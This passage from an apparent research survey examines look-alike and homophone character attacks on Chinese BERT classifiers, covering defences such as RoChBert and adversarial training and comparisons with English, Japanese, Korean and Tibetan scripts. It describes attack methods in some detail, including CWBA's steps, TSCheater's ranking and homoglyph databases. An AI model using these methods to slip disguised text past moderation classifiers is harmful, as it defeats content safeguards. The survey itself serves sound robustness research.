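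A program called node2vec then turns the graph into vectors. It takes many random walks along the links and gives similar vectors to characters that appear on the same walks, so 微 and 薇 end up close together whatever they mean. RoChBert keeps these vectors fixed so that later training can't separate them.

RoChBert runs the text through BERT as usual and, separately, through the table of graph vectors. A Transformer layer, the type of layer BERT is built from, processes the graph vectors, and RoChBert condenses the result into one vector for the whole text. It attaches a copy of this vector to BERT's output for each character, and a second Transformer layer mixes the two before the classifier labels the text. BERT itself still receives 狠 as an unrelated token, so any correction happens after BERT has processed the text.

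RoChBert also trains on altered texts. If an attack needs three changes to make the classifier mislabel a review, the version after each change goes into the training set with the original label. This includes the first two versions, which the classifier still labelled correctly but with less confidence. Each attack therefore yields more examples. On one set of reviews, Zhang, Li and colleagues had to attack only 17% to 25% of the training texts to get enough examples.

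### RoChBert's results

Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. In each cell of this table, the first figure is TextBugger's success rate with no limit on changes, and the second is its success rate when it could change at most 20% of the characters:

| Dataset | BERT | ChineseBERT | BERT with RoChBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp (reviews) | 97.45%, 69.26% | 93.25%, 42.67% | 64.45%, 34.92% |
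| DMSC (film reviews) | 78.75%, 60.19% | 92.20%, 59.37% | 36.36%, 29.22% |
| THUCNews (news topics) | 58.43%, 43.21% | 69.80%, 36.23% | 9.66%, 9.10% |
| OCNLI (inference) | 65.84%, 35.95% | 73.78%, 35.27% | 48.99%, 24.21% |

ChineseBERT was easier to fool than plain BERT on three of the four datasets when the attack had no limit. When the attack was limited, ChineseBERT did much better than plain BERT on ChnSentiCorp, somewhat better on the news dataset, and about the same on the other two. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail mainly because they lack information about the shape and sound of characters.

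RoChBert lowered every figure for BERT in the table, some of them sharply. The reductions of 59.43% and 39.33% reported in the paper's abstract are percentage points from a single favourable case, a different version of BERT on film reviews. The abstract also claims no loss of accuracy on unaltered text, which is roughly true for reviews and news, but accuracy on OCNLI fell by 2.2 to 4.2 points when the training texts came from TextBugger or PWWS, another attack first developed for English.

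To find out which part of RoChBert did the work, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on the film reviews:

| Model | Success, no limit | Success, at most 20% changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.75% | 60.19% |
| With graph vectors | 71.53% | 50.32% |
| With altered training texts | 68.01% | 48.01% |
| With both, simply joined | 73.16% | 19.36% |
| Full RoChBert | 36.36% | 29.22% |

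Graph vectors alone helped little, as Argot's results would suggest, and altered training texts alone helped only slightly more. The large drop in the unlimited attack came when RoChBert also mixed the two sources of information through its extra Transformer layers. One possible reason is that the model learns from the graph which characters are similar, and from the altered texts when to treat them as the same.

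The experiment does not establish that knowledge of shape and sound caused the improvement, because it did not test a version with the extra layers and altered texts but without the graph. If that version had done nearly as well, most of the improvement would have come from training a larger classifier on altered texts.

RoChBert also resisted an attack it had not been trained on. Training on TextBugger's texts cut PWWS's success rate against BERT from 67.66% to 28.06% on ChnSentiCorp reviews with the 20% limit, but the rate barely changed on THUCNews without the limit (81.31% before training and 81.08% after). PWWS was also only partly new to the model, because both attacks substitute characters of similar shape or sound and differ mainly in how they choose which words to alter.

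### Training on altered texts alone

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training set and keeps their original labels. If x' is an altered version of a text x with label y, and J is the loss, training tries to minimise

Σ J(x, y) + Σ J(x', y)

Adversarial training only teaches the model that 狠不错 should have the same label as 很不错 ("very good"), without giving it pictures or pronunciations of the characters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not try it against Argot, because generating the adversarial texts takes a long time and the protection may not extend to unknown attacks.

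Liu, Cai and Qi attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with 1,000 reviews from its training set, then trained it further on the altered texts that had fooled it. The success rate of look-alike swaps then fell from 31.02% to 15.72%, a relative drop of 49%. This is the paper's headline figure, but look-alike swaps were the weakest attack even before this training. The success rate of homophone swaps fell from 49.57% to 35.86%, and that of the composite attack from 87.50% to 60.34%. When the attacks did not have to keep the text similar to the original, homophone swaps showed the largest drop in percentage points, from 74.14% to 40.83%.

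Wang, Yang and colleagues examined whether training on one attack protects against others. They added 500 altered texts to the 4,800 JD shopping reviews on which they had trained BERT, and repeated this with texts from different attacks. Subtracting their reported reductions from the original success rates gives these figures:

| Source of the added texts | Argot | Genetic attack | BERT-Attack | ISSC |
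|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.22% | 68.70% | 30.88% | 97.06% |
| Argot | 45.21% | 30.62% | 22.08% | 62.50% |
| ISSC | 51.78% | 28.30% | 21.59% | 61.43% |
| Genetic attack | 61.01% | 23.90% | 23.27% | 68.55% |
| Liu, Cai and Qi's attack | 67.23% | 47.57% | 26.64% | 81.40% |
| BERT-Attack | 92.55% | 63.19% | 33.19% | 94.26% |

Training on Argot's texts more than halved Argot's success rate. Training BERT on ISSC's texts weakened ISSC less, and the attack still fooled the classifier 61% of the time, probably because its longer search can find replacements that the training did not cover.

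The genetic attack's column is the most informative. The attack was developed for English and replaces words with others that have similar embeddings, regardless of shape or sound. Training on Argot's or ISSC's texts cut the genetic attack's success by about 40 points, and training on the genetic attack's texts cut Argot's success by 35. We wouldn't expect this protection to carry over if BERT had only learned that particular characters resemble each other. It seems to have learned something more general, such as not to change its answer because of one or two odd words.

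Adding 500 texts from BERT-Attack had almost no effect, so a larger training set alone does not explain why the other extra texts helped. BERT-Attack favours likely words, and in a review a likely replacement for "good" may be "bad". Some of its texts may therefore have had the wrong label, which would make them poor training material.

The tables in both papers give only success rates, so they do not show whether training made the classifiers worse at labelling unaltered reviews. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this risk when they tested nine large language models on altered toxic text in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. A small number of altered examples, given in the prompt or through further training, could make models "overcorrect" and flag many normal texts as toxic.

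### Defences since 2025

Most recent work on defences concerns detecting offensive language. *SinoGlyphBench* cites a 2025 conference paper on improving detectors with homophone changes, which is the same basic idea as adversarial training. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real posts from the platform RedNote in which users had disguised words with homophones or near-homophones, and proposed a lightweight countermeasure. Real posts are a useful check because people don't choose their substitutions by querying a classifier hundreds of times.

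In *Harder to Defend* (2026), Kang, Lu and colleagues improved a detector by training it on generated texts that combine indirect wording with disguised characters. Because the texts contain both, the improvement can't be credited to the disguised characters alone. According to the literature review in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026), most improvements in robustness still depend on large amounts of added data or on tuning for specific kinds of alteration.

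### Do large models know what characters are made of?

Large language models learn from so much text that they might pick up the structure of characters without any special input. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (Wu, Stratos and Xu, 2024) tested this on a collection of 14,648 characters, many of them rare, by asking models to name each character's components in order.

Without images, Claude 3 named the first component correctly 70.02% of the time, the second 5.64% and the third 0.43%. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with 57.86%, 6.28% and 0.20%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may infer the first component from meaning. In 花 ("flower"), for example, the first component, 艹, relates to plants, while the second, 化, indicates the sound. A model that knows 花 means "flower" could guess 艹 without knowing the rest of the character. Knowing what a character means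 would help little with look-alikes, which often have unrelated meanings.

The researchers then asked models to identify the part of speech of a word, such as noun or verb. In one prompt they told the model to break unfamiliar words into components itself, and in another they supplied the correct components. On one dataset, GPT-3.5's score rose from 62.61 to 69.90 with the first prompt and to 73.46 with the second. ERNIE-Lite's score did not improve when it found the components itself (30.35 to 30.29), but it reached 41.29 with the correct components. GPT-4 improved only from 76.20 to 77.35. Results for recognising names and dividing text into words were mixed when models had to find the components themselves.

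So these models could use information about components when it was supplied, even though they did not reliably have it already. But Wu and colleagues did not attack the models, and ChineseBERT's results show that a better score on normal text does not imply better resistance to altered text. Newer models may also have much more information about components than those of 2024.

### What the defences suggest about the cause

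Some failures do occur because a model lacks information about characters' shape and sound. Liu, Cai and Qi noticed that replacing 不 ("not") with a look-alike or homophone often changed a review's label from negative to positive. A model that recognised the substitute as a form of 不 would have kept the negation.

Classifiers trained only on normal text seem to be vulnerable mainly because they rely too heavily on a few words or characters, as Wang and Li conjectured from AdvChar's swaps. The evidence fits this explanation better than a lack of shape or sound information. Adding shape or sound without training on altered texts usually helped little, while training on 500 altered texts halved Argot's success against a BERT model that had neither. The protection also extended to an attack that uses neither shape nor sound. Look-alikes and homophones exploit this reliance especially well because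 they can replace one of the key characters while a reader still understands the sentence.

If so, the underlying weakness is not specific to Chinese, but scripts differ in how many replacements a writer can make that readers will easily undo.

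## What the attacks require of a writing system

Liu, Cai and Qi asserted that character-level attacks on Chinese extend poorly to other languages, but they neither tested this nor gave a reason. A case for it can start from four features of written Chinese that the attacks seem to depend on:

- a large stock of signs, many of which look alike
- signs that share a limited set of components
- many homophones
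- signs that usually carry one unit of meaning and, in Chinese BERT, form one token each

If the attacks need all four features, they should work badly in scripts that lack them. This argument fails where another script has an equivalent feature or an attack doesn't need the missing one.

### Look-alikes

China's standard table of characters has three levels of 3,500, 3,000 and 1,605 characters, according to *OmniPrint* (2022), a paper about software that generates images of printed characters. The total is 8,105, compared with 26 letters in English. Unicode, the standard that assigns numeric codes to characters across scripts, has over 20,000 characters in its main block for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, according to *ShamFinder* (2019).

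In TextBugger, Li and colleagues replace English characters with look-alikes, such as 0 for o, 1 for l and @ for a, or with neighbouring keys, such as n for m. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that TextBugger explored only three look-alike pairs, far fewer than Chinese offers. That count is a little unfair, because Li and colleagues gave the three pairs as examples, not as a full list.

The number rises sharply if the attacker can use characters from outside the English alphabet. ShamFinder, a tool for detecting web addresses that imitate others, has a database of 351 look-alikes for the 26 Latin letters. That is more than 13 per letter on average, with 40 for "o" and 26 for "e". *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) counts 1,475 characters in the Latin script alone, including Unicode's extensions for Vietnamese and other languages.

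Latin letters have many look-alikes, but most of them don't belong in normal English text. A Cyrillic "о" in the middle of an English word is a sign of tampering, and a simple program can change it back to a Latin "o" before the classifier receives the text. No such rule works for 未 and 末, because both are ordinary Chinese characters.

A small alphabet can still provide what these attacks require if its letters combine into larger shapes. Tibetan is an abugida, a script in which consonant letters carry a built-in vowel that added marks change. Its 30 consonant letters and four vowel letters form syllables, and a dot called a tsheg separates the syllables. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) describes the syllable as a level between character and word, which sets Tibetan apart from English and Chinese.

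Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024) observe in *TSCheater* that many Tibetan consonants look alike and that vowels take up little of a syllable, so a syllable often has several close look-alikes. They list nine for one syllable, with similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. Their database covers 18,833 syllables, more than twice the number of characters in China's standard table, although Tibetan has about as few letters as English.

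### Components, and why English edits fail in Chinese

Argot finds look-alikes by swapping components, but an attack can also compare images of whole characters. Xue and colleagues did this for machine translation and found more effective replacements by comparing images than by matching shared components. Components help explain why Chinese has so many look-alikes, but an attack can find look-alikes without a list of components.

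They also create an obstacle that alphabets don't have. Li and colleagues note that n letters can form about 26ⁿ strings, far more than the number of words in a typical dictionary. Five letters can form nearly 12 million. Almost any small change to an English word therefore produces a non-word, which readers can usually correct.

Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip change a letter only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, because otherwise the attack might turn "cat" into "hat" and change the meaning. They had crowd workers label 600 news texts, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered texts and 85.71% on the altered ones.

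An attacker cannot simply treat Chinese components as letters and run an English attack on them, because most component swaps don't produce a real character. Replacing 子 in 好 ("good") with 马 gives 妈 ("mother"), and replacing it with 也 gives 她 ("she"), but most other components give no character at all. Argot, which attacks Chinese text, therefore rejects a change unless it produces a real character, whereas HotFlip, which attacks English text, rejects a change that produces a real word.

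Deleting a character is also riskier in Chinese because it removes a unit of meaning, while an English word is usually still recognizable without one of its letters.

Korean writing also has components, but it doesn't have this obstacle. Its letters stand for sounds and fit together into square blocks, one per syllable, and Unicode has a code for each of the 11,172 blocks that the modern letters can form. For example, changing the bottom letter of the first block in 좋다 ("to be good") from ㅎ to the similar ㅇ gives 종다, which is not a word. An attack that exchanged Korean letters would always get a block it could type, which makes Korean easier to attack than Chinese in this respect.

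Liu, Zhang and colleagues predicted that Argot would work in Korean and Japanese, and gave "hieroglyphics" as an example of what these languages share with Chinese. This is partly right for Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters, but wrong for Korean. Their prediction could still be correct for Korean because its syllable blocks, like Chinese characters, consist of parts that an attack can exchange.

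### Homophones

Mandarin has about 400 syllables if we ignore tone. The 3,500 characters in the first level of China's standard table therefore average about nine per syllable, and the full table averages about 20.

Readable sound-based swaps also work in alphabetic scripts, although Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe them as unique to "hieroglyphics languages". A writer can respell "night" as "nite", even though no dictionary of homophones would suggest it. The attack needs two ways of writing one sound, but they do not both have to be existing words. Languages with regular spelling offer fewer choices than English, but few spelling systems offer none.

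Japanese is the closest parallel to Chinese. Japanese typists commonly enter the sound of a word and then choose the characters from a list, as Chinese typists do with pinyin, and they too can choose the wrong word with the same sound. 天気 ("weather") and 転機 ("turning point") are both pronounced *tenki*, so 天気がいい ("the weather is good") can become 転機がいい. Readers would recognise this as a typing error.

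An attack on Japanese would need to look up the sound of whole words, though, because many Japanese characters have several pronunciations. For example, 気 is *ki* in 天気 but *ke* in 気配. Attacks on Chinese sometimes fail on characters such as 长 for the same reason, but the problem would be far more common in Japanese.

Swapping characters that sound alike can also change a sentence's meaning. Most Korean speakers now pronounce the vowels ㅐ and ㅔ alike, so 내 ("my") and 네 ("your") can be homophones. Swapping them would give a sentence that reads normally but has a different meaning, which an attack that checked only pronunciation would not detect.

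### One sign, one token, one meaning

Swapping one Chinese character for another makes a small change for the reader but gives Chinese BERT a different familiar token. It is hard to do both in English, because a misspelling usually leaves BERT with unfamiliar word pieces, and swapping the whole word gives the reader a different word too.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to swap whole English words, they required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they excluded common function words. With these restrictions, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Their letter-level attack on a different model succeeded more than 90% of the time, even counting only mistakes the model made with at least 90% confidence.

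SemAttack gives a closer comparison, because Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the same search on English and Chinese BERT. Using only typos as replacements, it fooled the English classifier on 42.4% of business reviews and the Chinese classifiers on 96.6% of news titles and 86.0% of WeChat descriptions. The script may not be the only reason for the gap, because the tasks differed and the Chinese replacement set had more candidates and included homophones.

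The English examples suggest another reason. Several typos that worked were real words: "got" became "hot", "best" became "bet" and "liked" became "lied". SemAttack chooses replacements by their embeddings, and BERT presumably has no single embedding for a misspelling such as "gopd" for "good". If so, many English typos in the candidate sets were of little use to the search, whereas almost every common Chinese character is a token with its own embedding.

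This advantage comes from the model as much as from the script. HotFlip mainly targeted an English classifier that reads text letter by letter, and a single edit could mislead that classifier much as a Chinese character swap does. After the attack changed "local" to "loral", the words with the most similar representations in the model included "moral" and "coral". A Chinese model that groups characters into longer tokens would lose the one-to-one match between character and token, even though the script is the same.

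Google's BERT code separates Japanese kanji, which came from Chinese, in the same way as Chinese characters because they share the same character codes. It does not separate Korean syllable blocks or kana, the Japanese phonetic characters.

### Five scripts compared

| Script | Signs available | Shared components | Different ways to write one sound | What a sign usually stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
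| Chinese | 8,105 characters in China's standard table | Yes, but most combinations are not characters | Very many | A syllable and a unit of meaning |
| Latin, as used for English | 26 letters, plus hundreds of look-alikes from elsewhere in Unicode | No | Some homophones and many possible respellings | A sound |
| Japanese | 2,136 kanji for general use, plus two sets of kana | In kanji, as in Chinese | Very many, mostly between whole words | A unit of meaning (kanji) or a short unit of sound (kana) |
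| Korean | 11,172 possible blocks | Yes, and every permitted combination has a code | Some, including words with ㅐ or ㅔ | A syllable (block) |
| Tibetan | 34 basic letters, which form at least 18,833 syllables | Yes, letters within a syllable | Many, because spelling keeps silent letters | A sound (letter) or a syllable, often with a meaning |

No other script in the table matches Chinese in every column, but each allows some form of attack. Japanese written mainly in kanji is the closest match, and English is the most distant. Most researchers who call a Chinese method hard to transfer are thinking of transfer to English.

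### Counting the possible texts

An appendix by Liu, Cai and Qi gives a formula for the number of altered texts an attack could produce. If a text has n words and each has S possible replacements, then every word has S + 1 options, including staying as it is. Leaving out the original text, the total is

(S + 1)ⁿ − 1

SemAttack's typo sets contain 5.03 candidates per word in English and 8.53 per character in Chinese, on average. The Chinese figure would be higher without SemAttack's limit of five homophones per character. With ten positions to change, the formula gives roughly:

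- English: 6.03¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 6 × 10⁷ texts
- Chinese: 9.53¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 6 × 10⁹ texts

A difference of only 3.5 candidates per position thus makes the number of possible texts about 100 times larger. But ten English words carry more meaning than ten Chinese characters. If a Chinese word averages 1.5 characters, as in 今天天气很好 ("the weather is good today"), ten words fill 15 positions and the Chinese total rises to about 5 × 10¹⁴.

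The candidate counts may also be slightly too high. The sets printed in the paper often include the original word or character. For example, the typos for "stay" include "stay". If the averages also count the original, the totals for ten positions fall to about 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁹. Chinese still has far more options, but the formula counts only the texts that an attack could try. It doesn't show how many would fool a classifier or how many a reader would understand.

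### Does a large script make HotFlip too slow?

Having more candidate characters could also slow an attack. Wang, Pan and colleagues, who introduced AdvChar, raise this objection to HotFlip because the number of candidates grows "by two orders of magnitude" in Chinese, but they report no timings for HotFlip.

The cost analysis by Ebrahimi and colleagues points the other way. Suppose a search keeps the b best partial results at each step and makes up to r changes to a text of L characters, with |V| characters to choose from. Up to a constant factor, the number of times it must run the classifier is

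- trying every replacement: b × r × L × |V|
- HotFlip: b × r, with an equal number of backward passes for the gradients

The size of the script, |V|, appears only in the first line. For a 20-character text with b = 10 and r = 2, trying every replacement takes 10,400 runs for an alphabet of 26 letters and two million for a set of 5,000 Chinese characters. HotFlip takes about 20 forward and 20 backward passes in both cases.

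HotFlip has to rank more candidates in Chinese, but ranking them takes much less computation than running BERT. Each embedding has 768 values, so scoring all 21,128 tokens at 20 positions takes about 325 million multiplications. A single forward pass through BERT's 12 layers takes at least 1.7 billion for the same text.

HotFlip also works on Chinese BERT despite the size of the script, with untargeted success rates of 81.4% and 95.2% in the SemAttack experiments. Attacks that try every replacement on the classifier take longer with a large script, but they could save time by using a short list of look-alikes.

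### Methods and the resources they need

An attack combines a method, such as ranking words or following gradients, with resources, such as a list of look-alike characters. Either may carry over to a new language without the other, and much of the disagreement about transfer comes from treating them as one thing.

AdvChar's method can run on BERT in any language, but on English BERT it would replace words or word pieces, because those are the tokens. It could replace "hotel" with another word, or the "son" in "johanson" with another piece, but it could not change one letter and keep the rest of the token. In English it would therefore be a word-level attack, which is more likely to change the meaning of the text. In that sense Liu, Cai and Qi are partly right, although their wording suggests that the method itself fails.

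Argot's ranking and search could work in most languages, but its look-alike search relies on a table of the components in each character and a model trained to compare Chinese characters. Its sound-based changes need a pronunciation dictionary. Using Argot on Japanese would require replacing or adapting the table, the model and the dictionary.

Such resources are becoming easier to make. *Quantifying Character Similarity with Vision Transformers* (2023) describes how to build them one script at a time, without any knowledge of components. A program draws every character in a reference font, an image model trained for that script turns each picture into a vector, and each character's 800 nearest neighbors go into a dictionary with their similarity scores. The dictionary is meant for matching strings that contain text-recognition errors, but an attack could use the same information.

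Cao and colleagues chose pictures for a similar reason. The rules for forming Tibetan syllables are complex, which makes it hard to find every look-alike by rule. They drew all 18,833 syllables in one font and compared every pair, about 177 million, using a standard image-matching formula. Syllables that score above 0.8 become candidates. The scores depend on the font, however, so two syllables that look alike in one font may be easier to tell apart in another.

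A shortage of lexical resources can be mistaken for a limit of the language. SemAttack found 2.38 synonyms per word in English but only 0.27 per character in Chinese, because the Chinese WordNet is small. When it used contextual neighbours from BERT instead of a hand-made database, it found 4.46 in English and 17.06 in Chinese.

In 2022, Wang, Xu and colleagues also wrote that two English attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, could not be adapted to Chinese because Chinese lacked the necessary language tools. Two years later, Wang, Yang and colleagues found substitutes for the missing tools and ran BERT-Attack on Chinese, where it succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts.

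Wang, Yang and colleagues say that some of the Chinese features used by their attack, ISSC, apply only to some East Asian scripts and not to Latin ones. That fits the sound-shape code, which records tones, stroke counts and the shapes in a character's four corners. Japanese kanji have strokes and corners, but standard Japanese has no Mandarin tones, so the code would need changes even for Japanese. The immune search isn't specific to Chinese, because it needs only a list of candidates and the classifier's confidence scores.

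Liu, Cai and Qi accept a similar limit for their own work, saying that researchers would have to design new replacements for each language to serve the purpose that homophones and look-alikes serve in Chinese. Argot has much the same limit. If needing new dictionaries counts as extending poorly, Liu, Cai and Qi's homophone and look-alike attacks extend poorly too.

Cao and colleagues, by contrast, expect their look-alike method for Tibetan to carry over to other abugidas, such as Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, because these scripts have similar encoding and many similar-looking syllables. They illustrate the idea with altered Hindi and Bengali text, but they attacked classifiers only in Tibetan.

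## Attacks tried in other scripts

Researchers have built visual or character-level attacks for English, Tibetan, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and several Indian languages, and most work to some degree. These results do not settle whether Chinese methods transfer poorly, because an attack on Tibetan, for example, may take only the general idea from Chinese attacks.

### Accented letters in English

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, attacked English with a program called VIPER, short for "visual perturber". VIPER replaces each character in a text with probability p, picking at random from up to 20 visual neighbours. It never queries the model. Eger and colleagues drew up three lists of neighbours:

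- one accented version of each letter, such as ĉ for c
- all characters whose official Unicode names refer to the same letter in the same case, which adds other accents and some foreign letters
- characters that look similar when drawn as images of 24 by 24 pixels

They used the first two lists for attacks and the third for a defence. Neither of the first two replaces one English letter with another, so VIPER avoids changing "cat" into "hat". The drawback is that every replacement comes from outside the English alphabet.

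The main targets used a variant of ELMo, a pre-BERT network that builds word vectors from letters. With 40% of characters altered, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on scored below 60% of their normal level. A program that converts spelling into pronunciation lost 40% of its performance when only 10% of characters changed. A classifier of offensive comments was much less affected, losing 30% only at p = 0.9, but its score could not fall far because random guessing already gets half the maximum score on the measure used.

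At p = 0.4, a five-letter word has a 92% chance of containing at least one altered letter, so the attack damages almost every word in the sentence.

Six people with native or near-native English tried to type out the original sentences. Even at p = 0.8, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. With the simple accents, they restored 75% of sentences exactly, slightly more than the 72.5% for unaltered text, where they also made copying mistakes. This test was harder than Argot's, in which volunteers saw the originals. Readers found the more varied second list of accents harder than the simple one, but the models did about equally badly with both.

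Eger and colleagues write that visual attacks need no linguistic knowledge and are therefore "straightforwardly applicable across languages". They did not test this, because all their experiments were in English. Liu, Cai and Qi later claimed nearly the opposite about Chinese attacks, also without testing it.

The foreign characters also make VIPER easy to undo. When Eger and colleagues replaced every non-standard character with the most similar standard one, the simple accents did almost no damage. Google's uncased English BERT strips accents before it splits text into tokens, so most of those accents would never reach the model.

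Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, used an image network trained on 4,378 characters in different fonts, sizes and rotations to find better lookalikes for English letters. Three volunteers then removed the poor matches, leaving 697 replacements, compared with 572 from the pixel method of Eger and colleagues. The replacements greatly reduced the accuracy of a classifier that reads letters one by one, partly because the classifier treated any character outside its vocabulary as an all-zero vector. The paper leaves Chinese and Korean to future work on the grounds that their characters have a more complicated structure.

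### Stylised letters

Social media users often decorate posts with letters that look like a different font but are separate Unicode characters. These characters include mathematical letters such as 𝒜, circled and squared letters, and the "regional indicators" that combine in pairs to form flag emoji. *Style Attack Disguise* (2025) describes an attack that replaces ordinary letters with them.

The attack ranks words without querying the target. A word's score depends equally on how much removing it changes a separate language model's representation of the sentence and how many extra tokens it breaks into when stylised. A light version then restyles words one after another until the classifier makes a mistake, using at most 25 queries. A strong version restyles every word at once and needs one query.

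On two English collections, one of film reviews and one of texts expressing emotions, the light version fooled DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers 41% to 58% of the time, with fewer than four queries on average. The strong version succeeded 68% to 87% of the time, but its rates on the film reviews, 87% and 77%, are about what one would expect if it had simply made the text unreadable to the model. The reviews have five possible ratings, so a classifier that guessed evenly among them would be wrong 80% of the time.

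DistilBERT replaces characters it doesn't recognise with a generic "unknown" token, while RoBERTa breaks them into many small pieces. Both models lose information about the text, whereas a Chinese look-alike can mislead a model by giving it an ordinary token with a different meaning.

The light version fooled three large language models with seven or eight billion parameters 88% to 99% of the time, counting only cases in which the model followed the instructions for giving an answer. The strong version succeeded less often, possibly because a text written entirely in odd letters leads a model to decode them. Large models may also give regional indicators meaning beyond the letters they represent. An image generator asked for a "cat" spelled in these letters produced a picture related to flags.

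*Style Attack Disguise* measures readability only with automatic similarity scores, which were about 0.96 to 0.98 for the light version and 0.80 for the strong one. Most people can read 𝒜 as A, but a whole paragraph of boxed letters may be tiring. As a defence, the paper has the model paraphrase the text first, which weakened all the attacks compared. It does not test Unicode's conversion rules, which turn mathematical and circled letters back into plain ones but leave regional indicators unchanged.

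### Marks that mislead models reading images of text

*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) shows that models that read text as images are vulnerable to combining marks, Unicode characters that attach an accent or similar sign to the character before them. These models should still be immune to characters that look identical but have different codes. The attack adds up to five marks per text and uses a genetic search to choose the marks and their positions. The search keeps 32 candidates and improves them over ten rounds, much like ISSC's immune search, and it needs only the model's outputs.

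| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation after text recognition | Translation quality | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Offensive-comment classifier after text recognition | Accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German–English translation directly from images | Translation quality | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering from character codes | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

The last system, built on Google's CANINE, does not use images. It represents every Unicode character without a fixed vocabulary, which was supposed to make it more tolerant of unusual characters, but it had the largest drop.

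The reader study was the largest described here. Of 200 people recruited online, 194 gave usable answers. They retyped short altered sentences, and 93.3% to 97.9% of their answers were correct. They also judged whether 12 other altered sentences were offensive, and between 80.4% and 99.5% of participants labelled each one correctly. They saw no unaltered versions, so it is unclear how many mistakes the marks caused. The lowest score was for a sentence that the classifier had labelled correctly, so that sentence may simply have been harder to judge.

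Removing the marks before the text becomes an image stops the attack completely. Boucher and colleagues recommend this where the marks carry no meaning, as is usual in English. It would damage Vietnamese text, where marks distinguish vowels and tones. The characters a script ordinarily uses therefore limit the available defences as well as the attacks.

### Gradients for English letters

The gradient search in AdvChar works on single Chinese characters because Chinese BERT has an embedding for each one. English BERT has an embedding for "boston" but none for the t inside it, so there is no derivative with respect to that letter. Changing the t to f also makes the tokenizer split "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on", three tokens that were not in the original input. HotFlip avoided both problems by attacking a model that took individual letters as input.

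*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* presents a way round it, called CWBA. An attachable subword is a piece that can follow another piece within a word, like the "son" in "johanson". CWBA changes letters by exchanging these pieces:

1. Rank the words by the size of their gradients.
2. Split each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if BERT would normally keep it whole. The first and last pieces are as long as possible.
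3. Keep those two pieces and represent each middle piece as a weighted mixture of all the pieces in the vocabulary.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, then pick actual pieces and join the word up again.

The weights come from Gumbel-Softmax sampling, and the search minimises

L = ℓ_adv + 0.1 ℓ_vis + 2 ℓ_len

where ℓ_adv is a margin between labels like the one AdvChar uses, ℓ_vis measures how different the new piece looks from the old one in an image, and ℓ_len measures the change in length. In one news item, CWBA changed "economy" to "econ0my", with a zero for the second o, and the predicted topic changed from business to science and technology.

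The joined word may not split back into the pieces the search chose. "Bo", "sl" and "on", for example, come back as "bos" and "lon". This happened to 31.2% of the altered words, but most of the texts still fooled the model, and the changed splits accounted for only about a third of CWBA's failures.

CWBA cut BERT's accuracy on English news from 95.1% to 3.2%, using about six queries per text. DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that also edits letters, left accuracy at 23.7% after 319 queries. CWBA also cut the accuracy of RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, three relatives of BERT, to between 2.8% and 7.5% on the same news. It made an average of 17.3 letter edits per news item, while AdvChar needed to change fewer than two characters in a Chinese news title. The English items are longer than titles, so these figures don't measure the difference between the scripts, but a single edit like "econ0my" understates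 how much CWBA typically changed a text.

Three evaluators per dataset labelled 100 sentences before and after the attack. Their accuracy fell from 90.3% to 80.8% on news and from 91.2% to 82.2% on business reviews. They noticed over 92% of the altered words and could correct more than 82% of them. So most altered texts kept their labels, but roughly one in ten evidently became harder for people to classify too.

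The CWBA paper describes its method as the first character-level white-box attack on Transformers such as BERT. AdvChar had already attacked Chinese BERT this way two years earlier, without the additional mechanisms that CWBA uses.

### Tibetan syllables

TSCheater, the attack by Cao and colleagues, replaces Tibetan syllables with look-alikes. For each syllable, it tries all the look-alikes and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Call that reduction ΔP. It also measures S, the fall in confidence when an "unknown" marker takes the syllable's place, and then makes the replacements in descending order of

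H = softmax(S) · ΔP

The attack therefore changes a syllable early if the classifier relies on it and a damaging look-alike exists. Argot ranks words only by importance, so it may start with words that have no good replacement.

Two earlier Tibetan attacks serve as comparisons. TSAttacker, from 2023, replaces syllables with others that have similar vectors, so it takes no account of appearance. TSTricker gets its replacements from masked language models. Cao and colleagues ran all three against classifiers for news titles and for sentiment. For each task they used one model trained only on Tibetan and three sizes of CINO, a model for several minority languages of China. The table gives the range across the four models, for the versions that replace single syllables:

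| Task and attack | Fall in accuracy, in points | Letters edited | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles, TSAttacker | 34.2–36.5 | 5.1–5.6 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Titles, TSTricker | 51.2–56.9 | 4.1–5.9 | 0.57 |
| Titles, TSCheater | 47.1–57.2 | 1.7–2.9 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Sentiment, TSAttacker | 15.7–26.6 | 7.3–8.1 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentiment, TSTricker | 30.8–50.6 | 5.5–9.2 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Sentiment, TSCheater | 28.1–43.9 | 2.1–4.8 | 0.73–0.84 |

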